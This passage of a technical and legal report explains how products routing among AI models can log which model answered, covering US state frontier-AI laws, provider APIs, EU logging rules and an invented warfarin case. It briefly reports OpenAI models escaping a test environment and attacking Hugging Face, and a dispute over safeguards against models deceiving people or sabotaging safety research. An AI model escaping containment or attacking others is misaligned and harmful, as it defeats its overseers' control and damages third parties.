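Companies outside these acts still have duties under other laws, including consumer protection law. The acts also matter to them because they need the developers' documents for their inventories. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists will help a product company identify covered developers, but the company will still have to ask which of their models exceed 10²⁶ operations.

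### A product with two covered models and one small one

Suppose a product company with annual revenue of $800 million sells an assistant that routes among three models. Developer A, with revenue of $2 billion, trained Model A with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Developer B, with revenue of $200 million, trained Model B with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The product company itself trained the third, a small model, with 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Both developers released their models in 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply, and all three models are available in all three states.

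| Document | Model A | Model B | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Developer A publishes it | Developer B publishes it | None required |
| Risk-assessment summaries | Developer A includes them in its report | None required | None required |
| Safety framework | Developer A publishes it | None required | None required |
| Disclosure statement | Developer A files it in New York and Illinois | None required | None required |
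| Independent audit report | Developer A publishes a redacted copy for Illinois | None required | None required |

The product company doesn't have to publish anything under these acts, because its revenue counts only if it has trained a frontier model. If Developer A had trained both covered models, it would have to publish transparency information for each but only one framework, and the auditor would examine its compliance for both models.

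The acts do not require anyone to publish a document about the assistant as a whole. A user could receive an answer from the small model and find no report on it, even though the product's other two models have one. The acts also do not require the product company to tell that user which model answered.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a model that OpenAI placed behind a router. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. OpenAI treated the model as High risk, but the Midas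 Project said the company appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that proxy tests and internal experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

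The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy and should have clarified the wording before release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The lack of a definitive test weakens OpenAI's factual claim, but whether the company broke the law also depends on what the framework required on the release date. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

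The dispute was about the framework's wording and the model's autonomy, not the difference between a model and a product. OpenAI's rerouting of risky requests to GPT-5.2 played no reported part in it. The rerouting mainly addressed misuse by people, while the complaint was about what the model might do on its own. If OpenAI had claimed that the rerouting satisfied its framework, the attorney general would have had to consider whether a safeguard in the product can meet a requirement placed on a model.

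California has since opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over another matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the start of October, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The announcement does not mention routing or identify SB 53 as the basis for the inquiry. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack.

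OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Those changes would add to developers' duties but would not extend the law to companies that only route requests among models. No reported complaint or enforcement action under the three acts has depended on the difference between a model and the product that serves it.

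### Federal attempts to override the state laws

No federal statute had displaced these laws by early December 2026. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission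 has the authority to override state laws. Developers should keep complying with the state acts unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revision was not yet public, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

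The bill as introduced would leave states free to regulate companies that deploy AI systems. A state could therefore still require a product company to disclose which model generated an answer, even if Congress took over regulation of the model's developer.

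## Deciding what the routing log must record and how long to keep it

Most users have no legal right to learn which model answered them, and most product companies have no legal duty to record it. To match an answer later to the system card of the model that produced it, a company has to save the details in a routing log when the answer arrives, because the provider may discard some of them within about an hour. The log needs one entry for each request the product sends to a router or a model.

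A single reply can involve several requests, because an AI agent may call other models while it works. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for companies that use its API, warns that one turn can produce several refusals. A log with one entry per reply would not show which models contributed to each reply.

### The fields and what each one proves

| Field | What to record | What it helps to prove |
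|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | The company's own number, the provider's request and response numbers, the conversation and the turn | Which entries belong to the same answer |
| Time | When the request arrived and when the answer ended, in universal time | Which system card, router settings and laws were in force |
| Requested model | The exact name sent to the provider and the name the user saw | What the user or the calling software asked for |
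| Attempts | Every model tried, in order, with the result | Whether a model declined or failed before another one answered |
| Serving model | The full version, and the point of any switch within the answer | Which system card applies |
| Host and region | The company whose servers ran the model, and where | Which host's safeguards and terms applied |
| Router version and rule | The version, the mode, the rule that fired and a dated copy of the model list | Which models could have answered |
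| Trigger | Difficulty, refusal, error, quota, user's choice or sticky routing | Why the router chose this model |
| Classifier category | The category exactly as the provider returned it | Which safeguard acted |
| System prompt and settings | The prompt's version, the reasoning level and the content filter | Which configuration produced the answer |
| User notice | The notice shown, or "none" | Whether the substitution was silent |
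| Output hash | A fingerprint of the delivered text | Whether a later copy of the answer is exact |

The log should distinguish "none" from "not reported". If the classifier field is blank, an investigator cannot tell whether no classifier acted or the provider's interface does not return that information.

A router's version number may not be enough to tell which models it could use, as with Microsoft Foundry's router. A company can save the list of available models each day and note in each log entry which list applied.

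A hash is a short string that an algorithm such as SHA-256 calculates from a text. If one character changes, the hash changes completely, so a copy with a matching hash is almost certainly exact. A mismatch doesn't prove that the wording was changed, because copying text from a screen can alter line breaks or formatting. The company should calculate the hash from the text it delivered, after its filters have run.

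### A filled-in entry

Suppose a company sells an assistant to IT departments and sends security questions to Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API, with fallback switched on. A user asks how a piece of malware spreads. A classifier declines the request, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers. The company might record this (all values are hypothetical):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | Company request 48213; Anthropic's request and response numbers; conversation 907, turn 3 |
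| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:02:19 UTC |
| Requested model | claude-fable-5-1, shown to the user as "Security expert" |
| Attempts | 1. claude-fable-5-1, declined before any output. 2. claude-opus-4-8, answered |
| Serving model | claude-opus-4-8, whole answer |
| Host and region | Anthropic's own API, United States |
| Router version and rule | Company router 5.2, rule "security questions"; model list of 3 December; Anthropic's default fallback |
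| Trigger | Refusal |
| Classifier category | cyber |
| System prompt and settings | Prompt version 31; default reasoning level; company filter version 8 |
| User notice | "A different model answered this question" |
| Output hash | SHA-256, beginning 9f3c71 |

Anyone reading this entry months later can tell that the system card for Opus 4.8 applies and that a cybersecurity classifier caused the switch. If the entry contained only "claude-opus-4-8", the reader could still find the right system card but might think the company had chosen that model for the question.

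### What Anthropic's API returns

Anthropic's API supplies much of this entry when a company uses server-side fallback, in which Anthropic retries a declined request within the same call. The response includes a top-level model field, a fallback block that marks where one model takes over from another and gives the reason, and a usage.iterations list that records every attempt. According to Anthropic, the contents of each depend on how the switch happened.

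| What happened | Model field | Fallback block | List of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model declined before writing anything | Second model | At the start, with the trigger | Both models |
| First model declined partway through a streamed answer | First model, in the opening event | At the point of the switch, with the trigger | Both models, in the closing data |
| Sticky routing sent a later turn straight to the second model | Second model | None | Second model only |

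The second case can produce an answer written by two models. If a classifier stops Fable 5.1 partway through a streamed answer, which appears as it is written, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already on the screen. A log that took the model's name only from the opening event would list Fable 5.1 as the source of the whole answer. The log must also record where the switch happened, because a different system card applies to each part. If the answer is not streamed, Anthropic discards the first model's partial text and the second model starts over.

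A sticky turn has no trigger of its own, because no model declined it. The reason for its routing is in the entry for the earlier turn that fell back, so the company has to link the two entries by conversation number. The company cannot rely on Anthropic to supply the link later, because Anthropic keeps its sticky-routing record for only about an hour. That record contains a hash of the conversation and the name of the serving model, but not the messages.

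Three other details of the API affect the log:

- The name of the first model in the fallback block repeats whatever the company sent, which may be an alias. The name of the second model is always the exact identifier.
- A refusal counts as a successful response in web terms (code 200), so software that monitors only errors will miss it. Anthropic recommends recording refusals and answers from fallback models as separate events.
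- The classifier category can be empty even when a refusal has occurred. A classifier block and the model's own decision to decline share the same stop reason, and Anthropic tells companies to use the category to identify which classifier blocked a request. The log should store both.

A company that uses Anthropic's default fallback cannot look up in advance which model will take over, because Anthropic does not publish that routing for each model in its API. It does publish the permitted targets, which are enough to inventory the reachable models. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, while a request to Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8. A company that needs more certainty can name up to three fallback models itself.

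If the requested model is overloaded or returns an error, Anthropic returns the error to the company, and server-side fallback does not switch to another model. Any retry with another model comes from the company's own software, which has to record the failed attempt.

A log of every request may also leave out part of the conversation. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a beta of message threads, which keep a conversation on its servers so that each request only needs to contain the new messages. Anthropic deletes a thread no more than an hour after its last use, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A company that uses threads has to link the requests and keep any earlier messages it may need.

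### Inspect and the missing refusal category

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. Inspect's logs record the model requested, the model that served the request, the number of fallbacks and the list of attempts. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect also began saving providers' request numbers in October, including those of retried requests. A company can therefore base its own log on Inspect's.

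Anthropic's current documentation shows the category of the original refusal inside the fallback block, but UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to this feature, states that Anthropic's API does not report the category when a fallback model answers.

UK AISI's description was accurate when Fable 5 launched. In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the block named the two models but included no trigger. That month, Anthropic promised to add refusal reasons to server-side fallback, in a statement reproduced by Willison. Anthropic therefore appears to have added the field after launch, although its release notes from March to November do not mention the change.

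The reason UK AISI's guide still describes the old behaviour is less clear. The guide mentions models released in October and Anthropic's billing rules of September, so UK AISI has updated other parts of it. Inspect may request an older version of the fallback feature that lacks the category. This would fit with the guide giving Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. Anthropic now also permits Opus 5, and publishes the list of permitted fallbacks to companies that request the July version. The guide could also be out of date on both points.

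For a log kept now, Anthropic's current documentation is the better guide to what the API can return. Someone using Inspect should send a test request that triggers a fallback and check whether the saved data includes the category. If it doesn't, the log entry should read "not reported" rather than "none".

### What Microsoft's router returns

Microsoft states that Foundry's router always discloses the selected model in the response's model field. *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name* (Zairi, 2026), a user's report from January, seems to contradict this. It describes a copy of GPT-5 that a company had deployed under the name gpt-5-01. Azure's Completions API returned the model's full name and date, but the newer Responses API returned only "gpt-5-01". A Microsoft moderator replied that this was by design and that the Responses API had no separate field for the underlying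 model.

The moderator's answer does not appear to apply to the router. Zairi's deployment contained a single model and did not use the router, and a Microsoft guide to the Responses API from about June 2026 shows a request to a deployment called model-router that returns "gpt-4.1-nano". That name has no version date. A Microsoft sample for the Chat Completions API shows the router returning "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", which identifies the exact version. A company that uses the Responses API may therefore have to find the version in its dated copy of the pool.

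The moderator's answer may no longer hold for an ordinary deployment. According to Microsoft's later guide, the field always returns the model that handled the request, but each single-model deployment in the guide's sample has the same name as its model, so the output would look the same if the API returned the deployment's name instead. A company can settle this by deploying a model under an unrelated name, sending one request and reading the field. It should also keep a dated table of its deployments and the model version each one uses, as the moderator advised.

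The router's response is less useful for explaining why a particular model answered. Microsoft's sample response has no field for earlier attempts, the router's version or the rule that applied. The calling software isn't involved in failover, so the log would probably name the second model and omit the one that failed. Response times may be evidence of a failed attempt but cannot prove it.

Azure's monitoring tools provide some of the missing information. Customers can split request counts by model name and version, but only in one-minute totals. The totals show which models were in use during a given minute, but they identify the model behind a particular answer only if no other model answered in that minute.

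Azure can also produce more detailed resource logs, but it does not collect them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, according to a 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. A company that creates the setting only after a harmful answer will have no resource logs for that answer. Companies that send requests through Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway, can have it log the model name and token counts for each request, and optionally the messages themselves.

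The table compares the two providers' documented responses with the log entry described earlier.

| Field | Anthropic's server-side fallback | Foundry's router |
|---|---|---|
| Serving model | Yes | Yes, but the Responses API sample omits the version date |
| Attempts | Yes | Not in the sample |
| Trigger | Yes, when a model declines | Not in the sample |
| Classifier category | Yes, but it can be empty | Content-filter results, but no reason for the routing |
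| Router version and rule | The default routing is unpublished | Not in the sample |
| System prompt version, user notice, output hash | The company adds them | The company adds them |

### Bedrock, OpenRouter and OpenTelemetry

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. When Fable 5 declines a request on Bedrock, the company running the product sends a second request to another model, so the refusal and the answer arrive in separate responses. AWS can attach a billing token to the refusal, but the token is sometimes empty, so it cannot reliably link the two. The company should therefore assign its own ID number to the first request and reuse it for the second.

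Bedrock also has a prompt router, which reports the model it chose in a separate part of the response called the trace. Software that saves only the answer's text would lose that information. OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many developers, puts the name of the model that answered in the response's model field. According to UK AISI, Inspect has calculated the cost of requests routed through OpenRouter and Bedrock at the serving model's rate since October 2026. This calculation requires identifying the serving model.

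Companies that use several providers can store the results in a common format such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It has one attribute for the model requested (gen_ai.request.model) and another for the model that responded (gen_ai.response.model). If the two differ, a substitution may have occurred, or the first name may be an alias for the second. The names are not enough to explain a switch, so the company still has to add what triggered it, which attempts were made and what the user was told.

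Anthropic began offering OpenTelemetry export in beta on 14 October 2026. A company that turns it on should compare a few exported records with the original responses, particularly for sticky turns and answers produced by two models, before it relies on the export alone.

### Which logs the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so an ordinary routed chatbot is outside them. Three articles divide the work.

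| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider of the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, though other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. The Act does not define when the six months start. The natural reading is that they run separately for each entry, from when the system creates it.

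Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It does not mention routers or serving models, and the Act prescribes particular log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. There is still a strong argument that a high-risk routed system has to log which model answered each request. Adding a model to the pool can be a substantial modification, and without the model's name the log would not show when the new model began answering.

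The words "under its control" limit the duty. If one model fails and Microsoft's router moves to another, the product company may never receive a record of the first attempt and so cannot keep one. A company that builds a high-risk product should require those records in its written agreement with the router operator.

The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market, far longer than it must keep the logs. Old inventories, router settings and system prompts belong with that documentation, because a log entry that refers to "prompt version 31" is of little use if the company has deleted that version.

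The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and a draft reached the ballot stage in 2025. A company should check which edition is current before citing it in a contract. Even a final ISO/IEC standard would not by itself give a company the Act's presumption of compliance. The European Commission would first have to publish a reference to a European version in the EU's Official Journal.

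### How long to keep an ordinary product's log

Companies outside these rules must choose their own retention period. Six months is a reasonable starting point for the routing fields, but someone can bring a legal claim years after the product gave the answer. A company that offers medical or financial information may therefore need to keep those fields longer than one that offers a writing assistant.

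Storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete routing fields early. If an entry takes up 1.5 kilobytes and the product gives a million answers a day, six months of entries take up about 275 gigabytes:

1.5 kilobytes × 1,000,000 × 183 days ≈ 275 gigabytes

Conversation text takes up more space than the routing fields and reveals more about the people involved. A company can delete the text sooner, for example after 30 days, and keep the routing fields. It also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular conversations as soon as it receives a complaint or an order from an authority. If a product's users tend to complain late, the company needs to keep the text longer too, so that it still exists when a complaint arrives.

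### Making changes to the log detectable

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it could have edited it after the event. Errors can alter logs too. Until a release on 25 October 2026, Inspect could change a model's logged inputs and outputs if an agent later edited a message, according to UK AISI. A company should immediately save a fixed copy of each entry and calculate its hash.

It can connect the entries in a hash chain, in which each hash depends on the previous one:

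*hash*ᵢ = SHA-256(*hash*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *entry*ᵢ)

If someone changes entry 500 in a hash-chained log of 10,000 entries, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the 9,500 hashes after it. A checker can find the change by recalculating the chain from the beginning.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and then recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the company can send the latest hash each day to an outside party, such as a timestamping service or an auditor. If someone later changes an entry made before a hash was sent, the recalculated hash won't match the outside copy. The outside party needs only the hash, so it learns nothing about users' conversations.

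A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or one that the company never wrote. Comparing the log with the provider's bill can help find missing entries. Anthropic's list of attempts is also its billing record, so the company can compare the attempts it logged for each model with what it paid. Some attempts will not appear as charges, because Anthropic does not bill for certain categories of refusal if the model has written nothing.

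Staff who maintain the router should not be able to delete its log. Otherwise, a person whose mistake caused a harmful answer could remove the evidence.

### Personal data and zero-retention contracts

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A routing log without conversation text can still be personal data if its entries contain an account number. The company can replace the account number with a code and store the key separately, but the data remains personal as long as someone can link the code back to the account number.

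The trigger and category fields need care. An entry showing that a product switched models because a user seemed acutely distressed may reveal information about that person's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. A cybersecurity flag against a named employee could look like an accusation, even though such flags are often wrong, so the log should record that a classifier flagged the request, not that the user attempted an attack. Few people should have access to these fields.

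A hash of the answer is not always anonymous either. Anyone can hash a short answer such as "Yes" and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a random string, known as a salt, to the text before hashing it. If it later deletes the text and the salt, nobody can test guesses against the hash, and the chain of entries remains intact. But the company can then no longer check a copy that a user produces. It has to decide whether anonymity or the ability to check copies matters more for its product, and it may keep salts longer than text if it restricts access to them.

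Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after responding. The provider may still be able to keep routing fields, depending on whether the contract's definition of customer data includes identifiers, categories and hashes. The provider should settle this before it starts logging, since even a routing log without text could breach a broadly worded contract.

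The choice of model can also conflict with these contracts. Anthropic says it retains data for 30 days for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and doesn't offer these models with zero retention unless it expressly authorises an exception. This rule probably applies even when Fable declines a request and an Opus model answers it, because Fable has still processed the request. The inventory of reachable models should therefore include each model's retention terms. If a product promises zero retention, its router must not be able to reach a model that requires data to be stored.

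### What the providers keep

A provider's own records could fill gaps in a company's log, but their documentation covers only part of what they hold.

| Provider | What is documented | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A sticky-routing record for about an hour; 30-day data retention for Fable models | How long it keeps a classifier's decision on a particular request |
| Microsoft | Automatic usage metrics; resource logs if the customer turns them on; the router does not store prompts | Whether it keeps the router's reason for choosing a model |
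| OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Message data naming the model that responded, as reported by users | How long it keeps routing data, and whether it records the trigger |

Microsoft also states that every request through the Responses API is "logged with the selected model, latency, and token usage". But Azure's detailed resource logs depend on the customer's settings, so a customer may not be able to retrieve an entry for every past request. A company should test this by picking an answer from the previous week and trying to find its record.

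Providers can also change what they return from records they already hold. Organisations on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve activity records and conversation transcripts through the Compliance API. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic removed file names and document titles from the activity records, including those from before the change. Organisations could still look up the names with a separate access key, but any that had relied on the activity records alone lost part of them.

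A product company should copy the provider records it needs into its own log while they are still available. Its contract with the provider should state which routing records the provider keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over after a complaint.

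## Reconstructing which model gave a harmful answer

A user who complains about an answer can usually provide a screenshot and an approximate date, but not the name of the model that generated it. An investigator therefore has to start from the text the user saw and work back through the records of each company that handled the request.

This section works through an invented case. A company sells a general assistant that routes requests among three models from outside developers. Model A, a fast model, answers most requests. The router usually sends health questions to Model B, a larger model. Model C, an older model on a different host, takes over when Model B is overloaded. All requests pass through a gateway, which forwards them to the models' hosts.

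On 4 December 2026 a user in Vienna complains that three weeks earlier the assistant told her she could safely take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and she spent two nights in hospital.

### Freezing the records and finding the message

The company first stops deleting all records relevant to the complaint. It normally deletes conversation text after 30 days, so it has about a week left to save this conversation. An employee who does not maintain the router copies the routing log for the reported date and the days on either side. They also save the model list, the router's rules, the system prompt and the table that matches model names to versions, as they stood at the time. The company also asks the gateway, the hosts and the model developers to preserve their records, although some short-lived ones will already be gone.

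The neighbouring days matter because the date in the complaint may differ from the date in the log. The user's screenshot shows 00:41 on 13 November. Vienna is an hour ahead of universal time in winter, so the log records the answer at 23:41 on 12 November.

The user's account leads to a conversation with two answers to the same question, because she pressed "Regenerate" after reading the first. The answer at 23:40 warned against the combination, and the one at 23:41 called it safe. An investigator who searched only for the question could have blamed the model that gave the correct warning.

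The user has also pasted the answer into her email, but the email program changed the line breaks, so the hash of that copy does not match the one in the log. The investigator instead compares the wording with the stored text and finds no difference. The stored text matches the hash in the log, so the company has the answer exactly as it delivered it.

### Joining the product, gateway and developer logs

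The product log shows what the user asked for and received. The gateway log shows which models it tried, and the log of the host or developer shows which model ran. The investigator can match entries across the three logs because the product's entry contains the gateway's number for the request, and the gateway's entry contains the host's number for the response.

The BoltAI support request *Error on openrouter* includes a real gateway record of this kind. The user suspected that the BoltAI app was requesting the wrong model and pasted in an entry from the OpenRouter gateway, which listed a generation number, the time, OpenAI as the provider and openai/gpt-4o-mini as the model. The entry is good evidence of which model OpenRouter recorded, but BoltAI would also need its own record of the user's selection to find out whether the app had requested the wrong one.

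If the logs share no identifier, an investigator can try to match entries by time and length. The OpenRouter entry lists two token counts for the same prompt, 23,858 and 23,870, probably because systems split text into tokens differently. The investigator therefore has to allow for small differences in length, and on a busy product several requests may match.

In the invented case the identifiers are complete, and the joined record looks like this:

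| Time on 12 November (UTC) | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 23:41:02 | Product | Answer regenerated; rule "health"; Model B requested |
| 23:41:03 | Gateway | Attempt 1, Model B: error, host overloaded |
| 23:41:04 | Gateway | Attempt 2, Model C: accepted |
| 23:41:05 | Model C's host | Request received for "model-c"; version of 19 August running |
| 23:41:11 | Product | Whole answer delivered; no notice shown to the user |

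### Reading the attempts and fixing the version

Model B never produced any text, so Model C is the serving model. The error message shows that the switch was a failover, not a safety fallback. The investigator also checks whether another model contributed to the answer. For example, another model could have searched for drug information and passed a summary to Model C. The conversation has no other requests for that turn, so Model C wrote the whole answer.

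The name "model-c" is an alias, and the host pointed it to a newer version on 25 November. Someone who looked it up on the day of the complaint would have found the newer version and read the wrong system card. The company's dated table and the host's entry both list the 19 August version, so that version's system card applies.

### Replaying the conversation

The investigator then sends the saved conversation directly to the August version of Model C, with the original system prompt and settings, because the router might now choose a different model. Since a model can give different answers to the same question, the investigator runs 200 replays on each model, and a pharmacist grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Eighteen of Model C's answers call the combination safe, compared with four of Model A's and one of Model B's.

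A replay will rarely reproduce the original wording. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared the output of API services with that of their own copies of two openly available models. Even with the models set to always choose the most likely next token, which should remove randomness, the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts. The researchers attributed this to small variations in how graphics chips calculate and to differences between the services' software.

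The joined logs establish that Model C wrote the original answer. Eighteen harmful replays do not prove this, and a failure to reproduce the text would not rule it out. The replay is more useful for finding the cause. If the harmful answers almost disappear when the investigator removes the company's system prompt, the company's instructions probably contributed. The company cannot run this test if the developer has withdrawn the August version.

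### The finding with full logs, one log and none

How much the company can establish depends on which records survive.

| Question | Full logs | Product log only | No log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Model C | Model C, according to the gateway's response | Model A, B or C, each with a probability |
| Which version? | 19 August | 19 August, if the company kept its table of aliases | Unknown |
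| Which host? | The host confirms that it ran the model | The host named in the contract, unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Why that model? | Model B was overloaded | Unknown, though failover is likely | Unknown |
| Did the user see a notice? | No | No | Only the user's account and screenshot |
| Which system card applies? | Model C, August version | Probably the same one | None can be assigned |

The middle column assumes that the product log includes the model name from the gateway's response. If the log stored only the requested model, it would point to Model B, which produced no part of the answer. That would be worse than having no log, because the company would have no reason to doubt the record.

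### Asking the chatbot which model it is

The assistant's reply to a user who asks which model it is would be weak evidence. Three weeks after the event, the question goes to whichever model the router chooses that day. A model also cannot inspect the router's records. It bases its reply on its training and instructions, and the product company may have told it to give only the product's name.

Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to four openly available models, 500 times for each version tested. At best, the models named their model family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or whether they were compressed copies, the models often refused or made up a figure, and fewer than 5% of the replies were right. Cai and colleagues then gave three of the models a system prompt saying that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. Most replies followed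 the instruction, although a few contradicted it.

In many routed products, a model's family name would not help much in identifying which model answered. The reply "I am Claude" could come from Fable 5.1 or from the Opus model that takes over when Fable declines a request. A product company could put the serving model's exact name in the system prompt so that the model can repeat it, but the reply would then be only as reliable as the prompt, and storing the name in the log is simpler.

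### Estimating the model when no log exists

Without a log, the company can estimate how likely each model is to have written the answer. The estimate uses each model's share of the traffic, *s*, and the proportion of its answers that are harmful, *h*. By Bayes' rule:

P(model *i* wrote it, given that it was harmful) = *sᵢhᵢ* / (*s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*h*ₙ)

Suppose Models A, B and C write 70%, 25% and 5% of all the product's answers. Their harmful-answer rates are 0.2%, 0.05% and 0.5%. In 100,000 answers:

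| Model | Answers written | Harmful answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 | 140 | 140 / 177.5 = 79% |
| B | 25,000 | 12.5 | 12.5 / 177.5 = 7% |
| C | 5,000 | 25 | 25 / 177.5 = 14% |

Model A looks like the obvious suspect, even though Model C gives harmful answers more than twice as often, because Model A writes so many more answers. But the router does not treat health questions like the rest of the traffic. It sends 10% of them to Model A and 60% to Model B, while the other 30% reach Model C because Model B is overloaded. In 100,000 answers to health questions:

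| Model | Answers written | Harmful answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 20 | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| B | 60,000 | 30 | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| C | 30,000 | 150 | 150 / 200 = 75% |

The models and their harmful-answer rates are the same in both tables, but the different routing changes the most likely model from A to C. A company that has lost its log entries therefore still needs the routing rule that was in force when the model gave the answer. If the company introduced the health rule on 10 November and had previously routed health questions like all others, a harmful answer from 9 November would most likely have come from Model A, and one from 12 November from Model C.

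A company should save its routing rules every time they change, with the exact time, because a daily copy may miss a rule that was active only briefly. On 24 June 2025, a misconfigured network rule sent much of the traffic for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces to the wrong backend service, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). OpenAI removed the rule after 13 minutes. Most requests failed, so the error was easy to notice, but a similar mistake that sent requests to a working model might not be.

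The estimate of 75% also assumes that the models' general harmful-answer rates hold for health questions. The replays offer a better guide, because they use the conversation in the complaint. Model A gave the harmful answer in 2% of replays, Model B in 0.5% and Model C in 9%. With the routing shares for health questions, the probability for Model C is:

(0.30 × 9%) / (0.10 × 2% + 0.60 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 9%) = 2.7 / 3.2 = 84%

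This figure is less precise than it looks, because Model B's rate is based on one harmful answer in 200. Its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.75%, in which case the probability that Model C gave the answer would fall to 59%. The company should report the range and the assumptions behind it, rather than state that Model C gave the answer.

### Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

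Even a complete log can contain the wrong model name, because the company usually copies the name from the response it gets from a gateway or host. Cai and colleagues explain that a host might serve a smaller or compressed model because it costs less to run, or a different version because the requested one is overloaded and the other has spare capacity.

An output test checks for such substitutions. The tester sends the same prompts many times to an endpoint (the address where a host offers a model) and to a reference copy known to be genuine, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

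Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the models to continue them. They collected an average of ten continuations of each passage, or 250 answers from each side. To compare two continuations, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the endpoint and the reference is then:

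Distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons of the reference model with itself to see how large a distance chance could produce. They set the threshold so that a genuine copy would fail 5% of the time.

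The test detected compressed or watermarked copies in a median of 77.4% of trials. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models, except some within Meta's Llama family, where it detected 75% or 76%. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than $1. Compression and different settings also change the answers, so a failure did not prove that the company had swapped the model.

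A host can make model substitution much harder to detect by swapping the model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an endpoint that mixed answers from a genuine model and a compressed copy of it. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that used only the genuine model.

A host might also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose queries are hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. The tester must run an authentic copy of the model on their own computers, so the test can't be used for models whose developers do not release the weights.

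### Resellers and newer tests

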